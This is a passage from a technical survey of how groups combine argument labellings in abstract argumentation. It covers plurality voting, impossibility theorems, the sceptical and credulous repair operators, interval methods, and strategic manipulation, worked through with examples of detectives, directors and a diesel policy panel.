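Iyad Rahwan and Fernando Tohmé introduced this *argument-wise plurality rule* in 2010, and Awad and colleagues later extended the analysis. Each member submits a complete labelling of the same graph, much as a jury judges the arguments the lawyers present without adding its own.

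In the murder case from the first section, suppose one detective believes the party evidence and two believe the crime-scene evidence. The team votes two to one on each argument, accepting the crime-scene evidence and rejecting both the party evidence and the presumption of innocence. The result is a complete labelling, the same one that two of the detectives submitted.

The rule satisfies anonymity, independence and unanimity, and a winning label still wins if more members switch to it. The rule does not select a label when two tie for first place, though a group can treat such an argument as undecided. Its serious defect is that the group labelling may not be complete even when every member's labelling is.

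### Rejecting an argument without a reason

Awad and colleagues' counterexample has five arguments. One story that fits it is a retail firm whose three directors are discussing a new shop:

- a: The firm should open a shop in the new district.
- b: Rents there are too high. This attacks a.
- b′: Rents there are about to fall. This and b attack each other.
- c: Too few people live there. This attacks a.
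- c′: New housing will soon bring in enough customers. This and c attack each other.

| | b (rents) | b′ | c (customers) | c′ | a (shop) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director 1 | in | out | out | in | out |
| Director 2 | out | in | in | out | out |
| Director 3 | out | in | out | in | in |
| Plurality | out | in | out | in | out |

Each director's labelling is complete. Director 1 opposes the shop because of the rents, Director 2 opposes it because of the lack of customers, and Director 3 thinks neither objection holds. The board rejects the shop by two votes to one, but it also rejects each objection by two votes to one. In a complete labelling, an argument is in if all its attackers are out, so with both objections out, the shop should be in.

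This is the discursive dilemma again, with the two objections in place of the findings on contract and breach. There are no ties and no director is undecided, so a tie-breaking rule or a ban on abstentions would not help.

### Four impossibility theorems

Awad and colleagues go on to ask whether any other rule could do better, and prove four theorems that limit what is possible. The theorems use some stronger relatives of unanimity and independence:

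- *Supportiveness*: the group gives an argument only a label that at least one member gave it. This implies unanimity.
- *Weak systematicity*: if every member labels one argument exactly as they label another, the group gives both arguments the same label. This also applies when the two arguments belong to different profiles. It implies independence, and adds that the group must use the same voting rule for every argument.
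- *Strong systematicity*: the rule must also treat the three labels alike. If all the members exchange labels in the same way, for instance by turning every in into out and every out into undecided, the group's label changes in that way too.

Strong systematicity is a demanding condition because it treats "undecided" as just another label, while many people would see it as a midpoint between "in" and "out".

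For each group size in the table, there is some framework on which no rule meets all the listed conditions. Collective rationality here means that the group's labelling is complete.

| Theorem | Group size | Profiles the rule must handle | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | multiple of 3 | all | anonymity, strong systematicity |
| 2 | even | all | anonymity, strong systematicity, collective rationality |
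| 3 | even | all | anonymity, weak systematicity, unanimity, collective rationality |
| 4 | multiple of 3 | all without ties | anonymity, weak systematicity, supportiveness, collective rationality |

The first theorem follows from three-way ties. Suppose a third of the members label an argument in, a third label it out, and a third label it undecided. Then let each third adopt the labelling of the next, so that in becomes out, out becomes undecided, and undecided becomes in. By strong systematicity, the group's label must change too. But a third of the members still hold each labelling, so by anonymity the group's label must stay the same.

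The second theorem applies the same idea to an argument that can be out or undecided but never in. If the members split evenly between those two labels, exchanging the labels rules out both for the group. This leaves only the label in, which no complete labelling gives the argument.

The third theorem assumes only weak systematicity. Its framework has two arguments that attack each other, and both attack a third. Suppose an even number of detectives are considering the arguments "the cook did it", "the gardener did it" and "the death was an accident". Half of them accept the first argument and half accept the second, so they all reject the third. Suppose also that some rule meets all the conditions.

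1. The accident must be out. If all the detectives submitted the same labelling with the accident out, unanimity would put it out for the group. Weak systematicity implies independence, so the accident is out whenever every detective labels it out.
2. The two accusations must have the same label. If the two halves swapped labellings, each detective would label the gardener argument as they now label the cook argument. By weak systematicity, the gardener argument would then get the label that the cook argument has now. By anonymity, the swap changes nothing, so the gardener argument already has that label.
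3. The accusations attack each other, so they cannot both be in. Since they share a label, neither is in. But the accident can be out only if one of its attackers is in, which is a contradiction.

The fourth theorem uses the directors' framework to show that the trouble persists without ties such as an even split. Arguments a, b and c each get one vote for in and two for out, so the reasoning of step 2 gives all three the same label. They cannot all be in, because b attacks a, or all be out, because a would then have no accepted attacker. They cannot all be undecided either, because supportiveness forbids a label that no director chose.

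Supportiveness may seem too strict here, since "undecided" could be a fair compromise between members who say "in" and members who say "out". Awad and colleagues also define a weaker version that allows this compromise, and under it the directors could leave all five arguments undecided.

Adding a third suspect shows how little this helps. Suppose the accusations against the cook, the gardener and the butler all attack one another, and all three attack the argument that it was an accident. Each of three detectives accepts a different accusation. Every accusation then gets one vote for in and two for out, so all three must get the same label. Everyone rejects the accident argument, so it is out, which requires at least one accusation to be in. All three must then be in, which is inconsistent because they attack one another. Labelling the accusations undecided also fails, because the accident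 argument would then be out without an accepted attacker.

The same construction works with n detectives and n suspects for any n of two or more, so it covers groups of five or seven, which none of the four theorems does. Booth, Awad and Rahwan (2014), in *Interval Methods for Judgment Aggregation in Argumentation*, state a similar theorem for every group of two or more. They replace weak systematicity with two conditions: the method must treat frameworks of the same shape alike, and the group's label for an argument may depend only on the votes on that argument, whatever other arguments are in the debate.

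### What plurality still guarantees

Awad and colleagues divide the definition of a complete labelling into five requirements and check which of them plurality meets. The result depends on the kind of labelling members may submit. A *stable labelling* is a complete labelling that leaves no argument undecided. A *semi-stable labelling* is a complete labelling whose set of undecided arguments does not strictly contain that of any other complete labelling.

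| Requirement on the group's labelling | Grounded | Stable | Semi-stable, preferred or any complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No accepted argument has an accepted attacker | yes | yes | yes |
| No accepted argument has an undecided attacker | yes | yes | no |
| Every rejected argument has an accepted attacker | yes | no | no |
| No undecided argument has an accepted attacker | yes | yes | no |
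| Every undecided argument has an undecided attacker | yes | yes | no |

The first column is trivial, because a framework has only one grounded labelling and all the members must submit it. Most of the second column is also easy, because plurality never makes the group undecided about an argument if no member is undecided about any argument.

The first row is the interesting one. Plurality never accepts two arguments when one attacks the other, even though it counts the votes on each argument separately. To see why, suppose b attacks a and the group accepts both. Write in(a) for the number of members who accept a, out(a) for the number who reject it, and likewise for b. Since plurality accepts both arguments, in(a) is greater than out(a), and in(b) is greater than out(b). Everyone who accepts b must reject its target a, so out(a) is at least in(b). Everyone who accepts a must reject its attacker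 b, so out(b) is at least in(a). Putting these together gives

in(a) > out(a) ≥ in(b) > out(b) ≥ in(a),

which is impossible.

The other requirements fail in the directors' framework if directors can be undecided. Suppose one director is undecided about the rents and dismisses the worry about customers, another does the reverse, and a third dismisses both. The first two are undecided about the shop, so the board is too. But the board also dismisses both objections by two votes to one, so it has no reason to be undecided about the shop.

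With seven directors, plurality voting can also accept an argument while leaving an objection to it undecided. Suppose three directors dismiss both objections and accept the shop, two accept the objection about rents and are undecided about the one about customers, and two are undecided about everything. The board accepts the shop, which gets three votes for in, two for out and two for undecided. But the board is undecided about the objection about customers, because four of the seven directors are.

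A stricter rule avoids this second problem. Under the majority method that Booth and colleagues describe, an argument is in or out only if more than half the members give it that label, and otherwise it is undecided. Members who accept an argument reject all its attackers and all the arguments it attacks, so if more than half accept it, those other arguments are all out. An accepted argument therefore never has an accepted or undecided attacker, and an undecided argument never has an accepted attacker.

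The majority method thus meets three of the five requirements for all complete labellings, while plurality meets one. It fails the two that require an attacker with a particular label to exist, because members who agree to reject an argument may each do so because of a different attacker.

Chen and Endriss, in *Aggregating Alternative Extensions of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, find a similar tension when members submit only the set of arguments they accept. Their quota rules accept an argument if at least q of the n members do. In any framework with an attack between two arguments that do not attack themselves, the group's set is guaranteed to be conflict-free exactly when q is more than half of n. But a group also wants to answer every attack on the arguments it accepts, which is easier to guarantee with a low quota. The nomination rule, with q = 1, accepts every argument that any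 member accepts, so it keeps all the members' answers to attacks.

No quota achieves both on every framework. Suppose c and d attack each other, both attack b, and b attacks a. Someone who accepts a can defend it with c or d, but not both. Under the nomination rule, if some members defend a with c and others with d, the group accepts a, c and d, although c and d conflict. For a higher quota q, suppose one member accepts a and c, q − 1 members accept a and d, and the rest accept nothing. Then only a reaches the quota, so the group accepts a without defending it against b.

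### Graphs on which plurality is safe

Awad and colleagues found two conditions on the framework under which plurality always gives a complete labelling, provided there are no ties.

The first uses the notion of an *issue*. Two arguments belong to the same issue if their labels are the same in every complete labelling or opposite in every one, with one in whenever the other is out. A member's label for one argument in an issue therefore determines their labels for the rest. If the framework consists of unconnected parts that are each a single issue, voting on its arguments amounts to one vote on each part.

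The second condition is that every argument has at most one attacker that is undecided in any complete labelling. Yining Wu, Martin Caminada and Mikołaj Podlaszewski proved earlier that an argument that is in under one complete labelling and out under another is undecided under a third. An attacker that is never undecided therefore has the same label in every complete labelling, so the members cannot disagree about it. Each argument then has at most one disputed attacker, and if the members disagree about the argument, those who vote it in vote that attacker out, and vice versa.

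The murder case meets both conditions, which is why the detectives' vote worked. The directors' framework meets neither, since it contains three connected issues and argument a has two disputed attackers, but it comes close. Without the attack of b on a, it would have two unconnected issues. Without the attack of b on b′, everyone would have to accept b′ and reject b, leaving only one disputed attacker of a. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker conditions will be hard to find.

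Chen and Endriss reach comparable results for sets of accepted arguments. If no argument has more than one attacker, any quota above half of the group combines the members' complete extensions into a complete extension. They also note that, on any graph, if an odd number of members choose between exactly two positions, majority voting on the arguments reproduces the position most members hold. Plurality voting therefore causes no problem in such a group, and the directors' example needed three different positions.

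### Members who see different graphs

All these results assume that the members label the same graph. Audiences that rank values differently do not, because each has its own defeat graph, as Lisowski and colleagues illustrate with their diesel experts. Awad and colleagues contrast their model with Bench-Capon's audiences but do not apply their results to them, so the conclusions below, which follow from the definitions alone, are not theirs.

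In the three-member example, each argument is in for two members and out for one. Plurality therefore accepts a, b and c together. Since a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a, this breaks the guarantee against accepting two conflicting arguments.

It fails because its proof assumes that anyone who accepts an attacker rejects the target. Member 2 accepts both a and b, since that member ranks b's value above a's and so discounts the attack. The proof still works for two arguments that conflict for every member. These include arguments with the same value where one attacks the other, and any two arguments that attack each other, because a strict ranking blocks at most one of the two attacks. The proof can fail only for one-way attacks between arguments with different values.

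However, an audience can consistently accept an argument together with its attacker if the attack doesn't succeed for that audience. On the diesel panel, plurality accepts the ban (A), the artisans' complaint (B), the charging-station objection (D) and the claim that there is no money (F). B and D both attack A, but this is also Expert 2's labelling, and neither attack succeeds for that expert. The panel's verdict therefore fits a ranking, unlike the three-member group's.

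Borda and majority merging both rejected the diesel ban, but voting on arguments accepts it, as two of the three experts do. The panel can defend accepting the ban with Expert 2's ranking, but it would have to explain why it puts the environment above fairness when two experts put fairness first.

A vote on arguments also keeps the verdicts that all members share. In the two-member diesel panel, both members accept the ban, but for incompatible reasons. The Borda and nomination rules reject the ban. When the panel votes on arguments, it accepts the ban and ties only on the artisans' complaint (B) and the subsidies (C), where the members' reasons differ. The panel should break the two ties together, because accepting both would ignore C's attack on B, which succeeds under every ranking since both arguments promote fairness.

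Plurality can give audiences a verdict that no ranking supports even when the framework meets both graph restrictions, as the three-member example shows. The only complete labelling of the shared cycle leaves all three arguments undecided, so they form a single issue, which meets the first restriction. Each argument has only one attacker, which meets the second.

The impossibility result carries over. Each argument in the example gets two votes for "in" and one for "out", so any anonymous and weakly systematic rule must give all three the same label. But every ranking accepts exactly two of them, so no such rule can give this group a verdict that fits a ranking. The proof does not assume unanimity.

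### A theorem for many-valued judgments

That argument depends heavily on weak systematicity, which a group might reasonably drop. The group may want to require more support for some arguments than for others, as a court does when it places the burden of proof on one side. A recent theorem applies to such groups.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, study judgments on connected questions that may have many possible answers. In one of their examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, and agree that GDP is the product of the other two. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion. But the product of the first two is €2,756 billion, so the medians are inconsistent even though each expert's estimates are consistent.

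Their model takes a set of questions, a set of possible answers and a list of the combinations that count as consistent. Labellings fit this model, with arguments as the questions, the three labels as the answers, and complete labellings as the consistent combinations. In a talk printed in Gaggl, Nieves and Strass's *Arg-LPNMR 2016 Proceedings*, Richard Booth left open whether the aggregation of labellings is part of judgment aggregation or the other way round, and this fit partly answers his question.

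Dietrich and List call a problem *non-simple* if there are answers to three or more questions that cannot all hold together, although they can once any one of them is dropped. For a non-simple problem, no rule can handle every consistent profile and also satisfy collective rationality, anonymity, independence and two further conditions:

- *Pairwise neutrality*: suppose the members divide into two camps, each united behind one set of answers, and one camp's answers win. If the camps exchanged answers, the same camp would still win.
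- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: the result stays the same if another member adopts it as their own view.

The directors' framework is non-simple because a, b and c cannot all be labelled "out", but any two of them can. The framework with the cook and the gardener is simple, because the label of either accusation determines all the other labels. The theorem therefore does not replace Awad and colleagues' third theorem, but on non-simple frameworks it applies to groups of every size and lets each argument have its own voting rule.

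The theorem also covers audiences, because the list of consistent combinations can be any list. For the three-member example, the list can contain the labellings that some ranking produces, each with two arguments in and one out. Any two of a, b and c can be in together, but all three cannot, so the problem is non-simple. By the theorem, no rule that meets the other four conditions can both decide each argument separately and always return a verdict that some ranking supports.

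### Whether to keep independence

Of the six conditions, Dietrich and List find independence and reinforcement monotonicity the easiest to question. They ask why a panel's estimate of GDP should depend only on the experts' estimates of GDP, when the experts' views on output per worker and the workforce seem relevant too. The same objection applies to the directors, whose opinions on rents and customers are their reasons for and against the shop. Awad and colleagues likewise doubt that independence is needed when the attack relation already records how the arguments depend on each other. The main argument for keeping independence is that a rule without it can reward members for misreporting their views, as Dietrich and List prove.

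A group can keep independence if its members can be ordered so that, on each question, the answers only rise or only fall from one end to the other. Dietrich and List mention such profiles. With an odd number of members, taking the median answer to each question then gives the middle member's answers, which are consistent. If the only labels are in and out, the median label is the majority label.

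The diesel panel has this pattern, with Expert 2 in the middle, which explains why plurality returned Expert 2's labelling. The directors and the three-member group lack it because, in each group, a different member is the lone dissenter on each of a, b and c, so whoever is placed in the middle dissents alone on one of the arguments. A group can check for the pattern once it has the labellings, but it cannot assume the pattern will be there.

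The group can instead vote on only some of the arguments, as premises, and derive the rest. If the directors vote on rents and customers, they dismiss both objections and open the shop, although two of the three don't want to. Dietrich and List warn that the result depends on which questions count as premises, and that there may be no natural choice in a system where everything is connected. In the cycle of a, b and c, no argument is more basic than the others. The members' comparisons of values are more basic, but the majority views on those comparisons also form a cycle.

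Booth and colleagues suggest replacing independence with a weaker condition called *directionality*. If no argument outside a set attacks any argument inside it, the group must label that set as it would if the set were the whole debate. The directors' dispute about rents is such a set, so their views on the shop and on customers cannot affect how the board settles it. The label of the shop can still depend on the votes on rents and customers, as it should. In a cycle, every smaller set has an attacker outside it, so directionality lets the group consider all the votes together.

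## Rules that guarantee a coherent group labelling

A group that gives up independence can vote on each argument and then repair any incoherence in the result. In *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* (2011), Caminada and Pigozzi describe three ways to do this for members who label the same graph. Besides coherence, they want every member to be able to defend the group's verdict in public without arguing against their own view.

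A majority vote can fail this test even when its result is consistent. In a variant of their example, three European leaders agree that they should nationalise a failing bank if and only if the bank is critical to the financial sector and nationalisation is legal. The first leader thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks nationalisation is legal but the bank is not critical, and the third thinks neither condition holds. The majority finds that nationalisation is legal, that the bank is not critical, and that the leaders should not nationalise it. This result is consistent, but the first leader must defend a decision they believe is wrong.

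Whether that leader should defer to the others depends on the kind of disagreement, according to a distinction Caminada and Pigozzi take from Philip Pettit. A witness who remembers a black getaway car can reasonably give way if several equally reliable witnesses remember a blue one. Giving way on the death penalty is harder, because a view on that is bound up with many other beliefs. Rankings of values look much more like views on the death penalty.

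### Three ways to repair a vote

A labelling is *admissible* if every accepted argument has only rejected attackers and every rejected argument has an accepted attacker. Unlike a complete labelling, it may leave an argument undecided even when its attackers' labels would justify accepting or rejecting it.

The procedure has up to three steps:

1. *First pass.* The *sceptical operator* labels an argument in if every member accepts it, out if every member rejects it, and undecided otherwise. The *credulous operator* needs only one member to accept an argument, provided nobody rejects it, or one to reject it, provided nobody accepts it.
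2. *Reduction.* The group changes an accepted argument to undecided if any of its attackers is not out, and a rejected argument to undecided if none of its attackers is in. It repeats this until every remaining in or out label has a justification.
3. *Completion.* The *super-credulous operator* starts from the credulous result. It labels an undecided argument in if all its attackers are out, and out if any attacker is in, again repeating until nothing changes.

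The order of the changes in the second step does not matter, because making one argument undecided never justifies the label of another. The reduction keeps as many of the first-pass labels as admissibility allows, and exactly one labelling does this. Two admissible labellings that keep different parts of the first pass cannot contradict each other, so they can be combined with every label still justified. A set of arguments, by contrast, can have more than one largest admissible subset. If a and b attack each other, the set containing both has two, one with a and one with b.

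The example of the directors' shop shows how the three operators differ. Suppose only two directors are deciding, and they also consider f, the argument that the firm should spend the money on refurbishing its old shop. The argument for the new shop, a, attacks f. Director 1 expects rents to fall but is unsure about customers. Director 2 expects new housing to bring customers but is unsure about rents. Caminada and Pigozzi use a framework with this structure.

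| | b (rents) | b′ | c (customers) | c′ | a (shop) | f (refurbish) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director 1 | out | in | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Director 2 | undecided | undecided | out | in | undecided | undecided |
| Sceptical | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Credulous | out | in | out | in | undecided | undecided |
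| Super-credulous | out | in | out | in | in | out |

The directors share no definite view, so the sceptical operator leaves everything undecided. The credulous operator takes Director 1's answer on rents and Director 2's answer on customers. Both objections to the shop are then out, so the completion accepts the shop and rejects the refurbishment. The board opens a shop that neither director was ready to approve. This seems reasonable, since each could answer the objection that troubled the other.

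The credulous result is not complete here, although both directors submitted complete labellings. The sceptical result is always complete when the members' labellings are. If all the attackers of an argument are out for the group, they are out for every member, so every member accepts the argument and the group can accept it too. Likewise, if an attacker is in for the group, it is in for every member, so every member rejects its target and the group can reject it too.

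### Two kinds of compatibility

The sceptical operator gives the stricter guarantee. The group accepts only what every member accepts and rejects only what every member rejects. Among the admissible labellings that meet this condition, the operator picks the one that accepts or rejects the most arguments.

The other guarantee allows the group to take a position where some members have none. Two labellings are *compatible* if neither accepts an argument that the other rejects. The credulous and super-credulous results are compatible with every member's labelling, provided the members' labellings are admissible. Completion preserves this compatibility. When the group newly accepts an argument, it rejects all the argument's attackers, so no member accepts any of them and no member has grounds to reject the argument. When the group newly rejects an argument, it accepts at least one attacker,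 so no member rejects that attacker and no member can accept the argument.

A rule that goes further and chooses the most definite labelling compatible with everybody may not give a unique result. Suppose the two directors disagree about rents and are both undecided about customers. The board could dismiss the worry about customers, or it could accept that worry, reject the shop and refurbish the old one. Both verdicts are compatible with both directors' views, and nothing in those views favours one over the other.

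### What compatibility costs

The operators leave many arguments undecided because they ignore how many members hold a view. One dissenter in a hundred blocks an argument as effectively as fifty. In the original case with three directors, every argument has at least one supporter and one opponent, so the board no longer rejects the shop without a reason, but all three operators leave every argument undecided.

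Large groups will often end up like this under the sceptical operator. If each of twenty members independently had a 95% chance of accepting an argument, all twenty would accept it only about 36% of the time.

As Caminada and Pigozzi note, the operators also make some members redundant. If one member holds all of another's definite views and some more, the first has no effect on the sceptical result, and the second has no effect on the credulous or super-credulous result.

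If a group's members between them hold every complete labelling, the sceptical operator returns the grounded labelling. The other two operators return the *ideal labelling*, the most definite admissible labelling whose in and out labels all appear in every preferred labelling. The ideal labelling sometimes decides more arguments than the grounded one. For example, if a and b attack each other and b also attacks itself, the grounded labelling leaves both undecided, but the ideal labelling labels a in and b out.

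The operators can also discard judgments that everyone shares. Suppose one detective again accuses the cook and another the gardener. Both reject the argument that the death was an accident. That argument attacks a proposal that the police should charge somebody with murder, which both detectives accept. The first pass keeps both shared judgments. But the group accepts neither accusation, so it has no accepted reason to reject the accident argument, which becomes undecided. The proposal then becomes undecided too. All three operators give this result.

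This example also shows how independence fails. If both detectives accused the cook, the team would reject the accident argument, although neither detective's label for that argument would have changed.

A *floating conclusion* is one that every position supports, but for different reasons. The philosopher John Horty considers such conclusions less secure than those supported by a common argument. Caminada and Pigozzi compare the problem with a case from the economist Klaus Nehring, in which a defendant must pay damages if there was a duty of care, there was negligence, and the negligence caused the damage. Each of three judges rejects a different condition, so all three deny damages, even though a majority finds each condition met. Nehring argues that a group should respect a unanimous conclusion when its members share a self-interest in the outcome, but may override it when they share responsibility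 for a decision, as judges do.

The detectives are closer to judges, and a team that cannot say whom it suspects has good reason not to charge anyone yet. Still, it would be odd for them to report being undecided about whether the death was an accident. The operators allow a shared conclusion only when there is a shared reason for it, which excludes some useful conclusions.

A group can also reach these results through discussion. *A Dialectical Approach for Argument-Based Judgment Aggregation* (Caminada and Booth, 2016) describes a game in which one speaker claims that everyone can accept an argument and another demands grounds for rejecting its attackers. In the sceptical version, any member who disagrees with a label may object, which ends the game. If the speaker rejects the accident argument by accusing the cook, the second detective objects and the speaker loses. The group accepts an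 argument exactly when the speaker can win whatever the opponent does.

### Interval methods

Booth and colleagues generalise the first pass. For each argument, let l be the number of votes for the more popular of the two labels in and out, and k the number for the other. An *interval method* has a fixed list of pairs (k, l) that count as a sufficiently clear win. If the argument's pair is on the list, the group adopts the winning label. Otherwise, it labels the argument undecided. The list must contain (0, n), so that an argument that all n members label in, or all label out, keeps that label.

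The sceptical first pass lists only (0, n), and the credulous one lists every pair with k = 0. Majority and plurality voting also fit, with ties counting as undecided. The most decisive method adopts in or out, whichever has more votes. The table applies these methods to a group of seven.

| In / out / undecided | Sceptical | Credulous | Majority | Plurality | Any margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
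| 7 / 0 / 0 | in | in | in | in | in |
| 4 / 0 / 3 | undecided | in | in | in | in |
| 2 / 0 / 5 | undecided | in | undecided | undecided | in |
| 3 / 2 / 2 | undecided | undecided | undecided | in | in |
| 4 / 3 / 0 | undecided | undecided | in | in | in |

An interval method guarantees compatibility exactly when every pair on its list has k = 0. A group that uses an interval method and wants guaranteed compatibility must therefore leave an argument undecided whenever one member accepts it and another rejects it.

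A method is *widening* if a clear win stays clear when the winning label gains votes or the losing one loses them. Plurality is not widening. In a group of seven, "in" wins with three votes against two for "out" and two for "undecided", but if the two "out" voters switch to "undecided", then "undecided" wins by four to three. The other four methods are widening. Booth and colleagues prove that the widening methods are the interval methods under which every attacker and every target of an accepted argument is out.

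The result of a widening method may be incomplete, but it can always form part of a complete labelling of some larger framework. The detectives reject the accident without an accepted reason. If they found a new argument against it, such as that the wound could not have been accidental, their first-pass verdict would be coherent without any change. The incoherence may mean only that nobody has yet stated a reason all the detectives share.

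Reduction and completion turn the result of any interval method into a complete labelling. By majority vote, the three original directors reject both objections and the shop. The reduction changes the shop to undecided because no accepted argument attacks it, and the completion then changes it to accepted because both objections are rejected. The board therefore opens the shop against the wishes of two directors. Voting only on the objections gives the same result, but someone must first decide which arguments are premises.

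Booth and colleagues prove that for any interval method without the compatibility guarantee, there is some framework where the repaired labelling accepts an argument that more members reject than accept, or rejects one that more members accept than reject.

The repaired methods lose independence but keep the weaker condition of directionality, because each change to a label depends only on the labels of the argument's attackers.

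If a rule satisfies both directionality and completeness, the directors' votes on the shop have no effect. Directionality prevents those votes from affecting the labels of the objections, and in a complete labelling those labels determine the label of the shop. This suits a board that wants its decision to rest on reasons, but it gives a director who cares only about the shop an incentive to misstate their view of the objections.

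Booth's talk in the proceedings edited by Gaggl and colleagues mentions two alternatives to repair. One settles mutual attacks first. When two arguments attack each other and the members sufficiently support only one of them, the group deletes the attack on that argument. It then takes the grounded labelling of the new graph. If a majority counts as sufficient support, the directors delete b's attack on b′ and c's attack on c′, and again decide to open the shop.

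The other alternative picks the complete labelling closest to the members' own labellings. To avoid double counting, it compares only one argument from each issue. A difference between in and out might count as 2, and a difference between undecided and either in or out as 1. For the three directors, five of the nine complete labellings tie at a total distance of 8. These are the directors' own three labellings and two others, each of which leaves the shop and one of the objections undecided.

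### Combining sets of accepted arguments

Members may report only which arguments they accept. Chen and Endriss showed that no quota rule always combines admissible sets into an admissible set. They also found that any quota above half the group does so if every argument that attacks another has at most one attacker itself. Each attack then has at most one possible answer. If enough members accept an argument to meet the quota, those members must all accept the same answers to its attackers, so the answers meet the quota too.

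The directors' original framework satisfies this condition. The shop has two attackers but attacks nothing. A majority accepts b′ and c′, which form an admissible set. They defend the shop against both attackers, but the set excludes it because only one director accepts it. Adding every argument that the set defends would include the shop, as completion does for labellings.

When several arguments could defend another against an attack, a majority may accept the defended argument even though no single defender has majority support. If the group then removes undefended arguments, it can end up accepting nothing.

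In *Merging of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Delobelle, Haret and colleagues (2016) merge the extensions of members' different graphs. They adapt *belief merging*, a branch of logic that combines conflicting bodies of information, and prove which methods satisfy a set of rationality conditions. They also find that turning the result back into a single framework is subtle, partly because not every collection of sets comes from a framework. For example, no framework has both {a} and {a, b} as preferred extensions, because a preferred extension cannot strictly contain another.

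This approach suits audiences better because it does not need a shared graph, but the familiar difficulty remains. A common rule in belief merging picks the set with the fewest total disagreements with the members. In the three-member example, it picks {a, b, c}, which no ranking supports, because that set has three disagreements and each member's own set has four. If the group allows only sets that some ranking supports, the members' own sets tie.

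### Members who are not coherent themselves

All the methods so far assume that each member's own position is coherent, but people taking part in a public consultation may hold incoherent positions. *A model to support collective reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2020) presents a model for online citizen participation that accepts incoherent opinions too.

A debate in this model consists of statements and links that express reasoning from some statements to another. In one example, residents discuss a new sports centre. It might destroy the character of the neighbourhood, or attract wealthier residents and businesses, which would reduce crime and so raise house prices. Each participant rates how desirable each statement is, from −1 to 1, and how far they accept each link, from 0 to 1. Participants don't have to agree on whether a consequence counts for or against the centre.

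The model compares a person's rating of a statement with an estimate based on its direct consequences:

e(s) = Σ w(r)v(sᵣ) / Σ w(r).

Here v(sᵣ) is the person's rating of the consequence that link r leads to, and w(r) is how far they accept the link. If a statement has no consequences, its estimate is its own rating. An opinion is *coherent* within a tolerance ε, a number between 0 and 1, if every rating lies within ε of its estimate. One participant rates the centre at 0.9, but the estimate is 0.59. The same participant rates less crime and higher house prices at opposite ends of the scale, although they accept that one leads to the other, so their opinion isn't coherent within any tolerance.

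Ganzer and colleagues combine such opinions in several ways. *Direct* aggregation averages the participants' ratings of each statement, and *indirect* aggregation averages their estimates. *Recursive* aggregation averages the ratings only for statements without further consequences, then works backwards along the links. A group can also mix the direct method with either of the other two. In the example, the centre gets about 0.08 under the indirect method and −0.33 under the recursive method, so the group is mildly for or clearly against depending on the method.

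The recursive result is coherent whatever the participants submit, because it gives each statement exactly the weighted average of the group's ratings for its consequences. But it ignores what people said about everything except the final consequences. If everyone rated the centre at 1 and its only consequence at −1, the recursive rule would give the centre a group rating of −1. Ganzer and colleagues regard collective coherence as the most important requirement and do not want a rule that must always reproduce a shared rating. Overriding people makes sense if they overlooked a consequence, but less sense if they like the centre for a reason that nobody entered into the debate.

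The model excludes cycles, so it cannot represent the three-member example. It also returns a degree of support, so a group that needs a yes-or-no answer must still choose a threshold.

### Using the operators across audiences

In the three-member example, two members accept each argument and one rejects it. The sceptical first pass therefore makes a, b and c undecided, and the reduction has nothing to remove. The credulous and super-credulous operators give the same result. No audience in the example would reach this all-undecided labelling, because an audience with any strict ranking of the values accepts two arguments and rejects the third.

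The result is compatible with the members' views, so nobody has to defend the opposite of what they think. In a member's complete labelling, "undecided" means that the attacks do not settle the argument, but here they do settle it for each of these members, and the group's label means only that the members disagree. In the original diesel panel, every argument has at least one expert for it and one against it, so the panel reaches no decision on the ban.

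Repair can make an argument undecided even when every member accepts it. Caminada and Pigozzi's proofs assume that members submit admissible labellings of the same graph, but an audience's labelling may not be admissible on the shared framework. In the two-member diesel panel, for example, both members accept the ban (A). The first pass accepts the ban, the objection about charging stations (D) and the claim that there is no money (F). It rejects E and G and leaves the artisans' complaint (B) and the subsidies (C) undecided. D attacks A on the shared framework. Neither member thinks this attack succeeds, but the reduction counts it and makes the ban undecided.

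Completion then rejects the ban because D is in, rejects the subsidies because F is in, and accepts the artisans' complaint. Both members hold the opposite view on the ban, and Expert 2's colleague also holds the opposite view on the complaint and the subsidies. The operator was supposed to prevent such conflicts between the group's labelling and its members' views.

Repairing the labelling on a graph built from a group ranking does not solve the problem. The panel's Borda ranking puts the economy above fairness and fairness above the environment, so the artisans' complaint is still labelled in and the ban is labelled out.

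Stopping after the sceptical first pass is safer for audiences. Each member's own labelling contains everything the group has agreed on, so each member can justify the result from their own ranking. The two-member panel can then approve the ban and leave open whether subsidies would help the artisans, but it cannot give a single set of reasons for its decision. The three-member group agrees on nothing, so it still needs a tie-breaking rule or a different method.

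## Strategic members and experiments with people

So far, every member has submitted an honest ranking, graph or labelling. But a member who can guess what the others will submit may get a better verdict by submitting a false one. Whether lying helps depends on which group verdicts that member prefers.

### Preferences over group labellings

*Pareto Optimality and Strategy-Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2017) examines the sceptical, credulous and super-credulous operators from this angle. Each member submits only one labelling, without ranking the others, so Awad and colleagues assume that members like their own labelling best and judge any other by its distance from that one.

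The distance between a group labelling and a member's own can be defined in two ways. Let D(L) be the set of arguments that a group labelling L labels differently from the member. Under *set-based* preferences, the member likes L at least as much as L′ exactly when D(L) is a subset of D(L′), so L must not add any disagreement that L′ lacks. This suits members who would not accept disagreement on one argument in exchange for agreement on another, but it leaves many pairs of labellings incomparable. Under *counting* preferences, the member cares only about the number of arguments in D(L).

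Each definition has a second version in which "undecided" lies midway between "in" and "out". The counting version counts a clash between "in" and "out" as 2 and a difference involving "undecided" as 1. The set-based version compares the two kinds of disagreement separately, and a labelling must do at least as well on both.

A group labelling is *Pareto optimal* if no available alternative is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. An operator is *strategy-proof* if no member can get a labelling they prefer by misreporting.

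### When another verdict suits everyone better

Awad and colleagues compare each operator's result only with labellings that offer the same guarantee. Among the labellings that offer the sceptical guarantee, the sceptical operator returns the one that decides the most arguments, so any alternative leaves some of those arguments undecided and is further from every member's own labelling. The sceptical result is therefore Pareto optimal under all four kinds of preference, even if members have different kinds.

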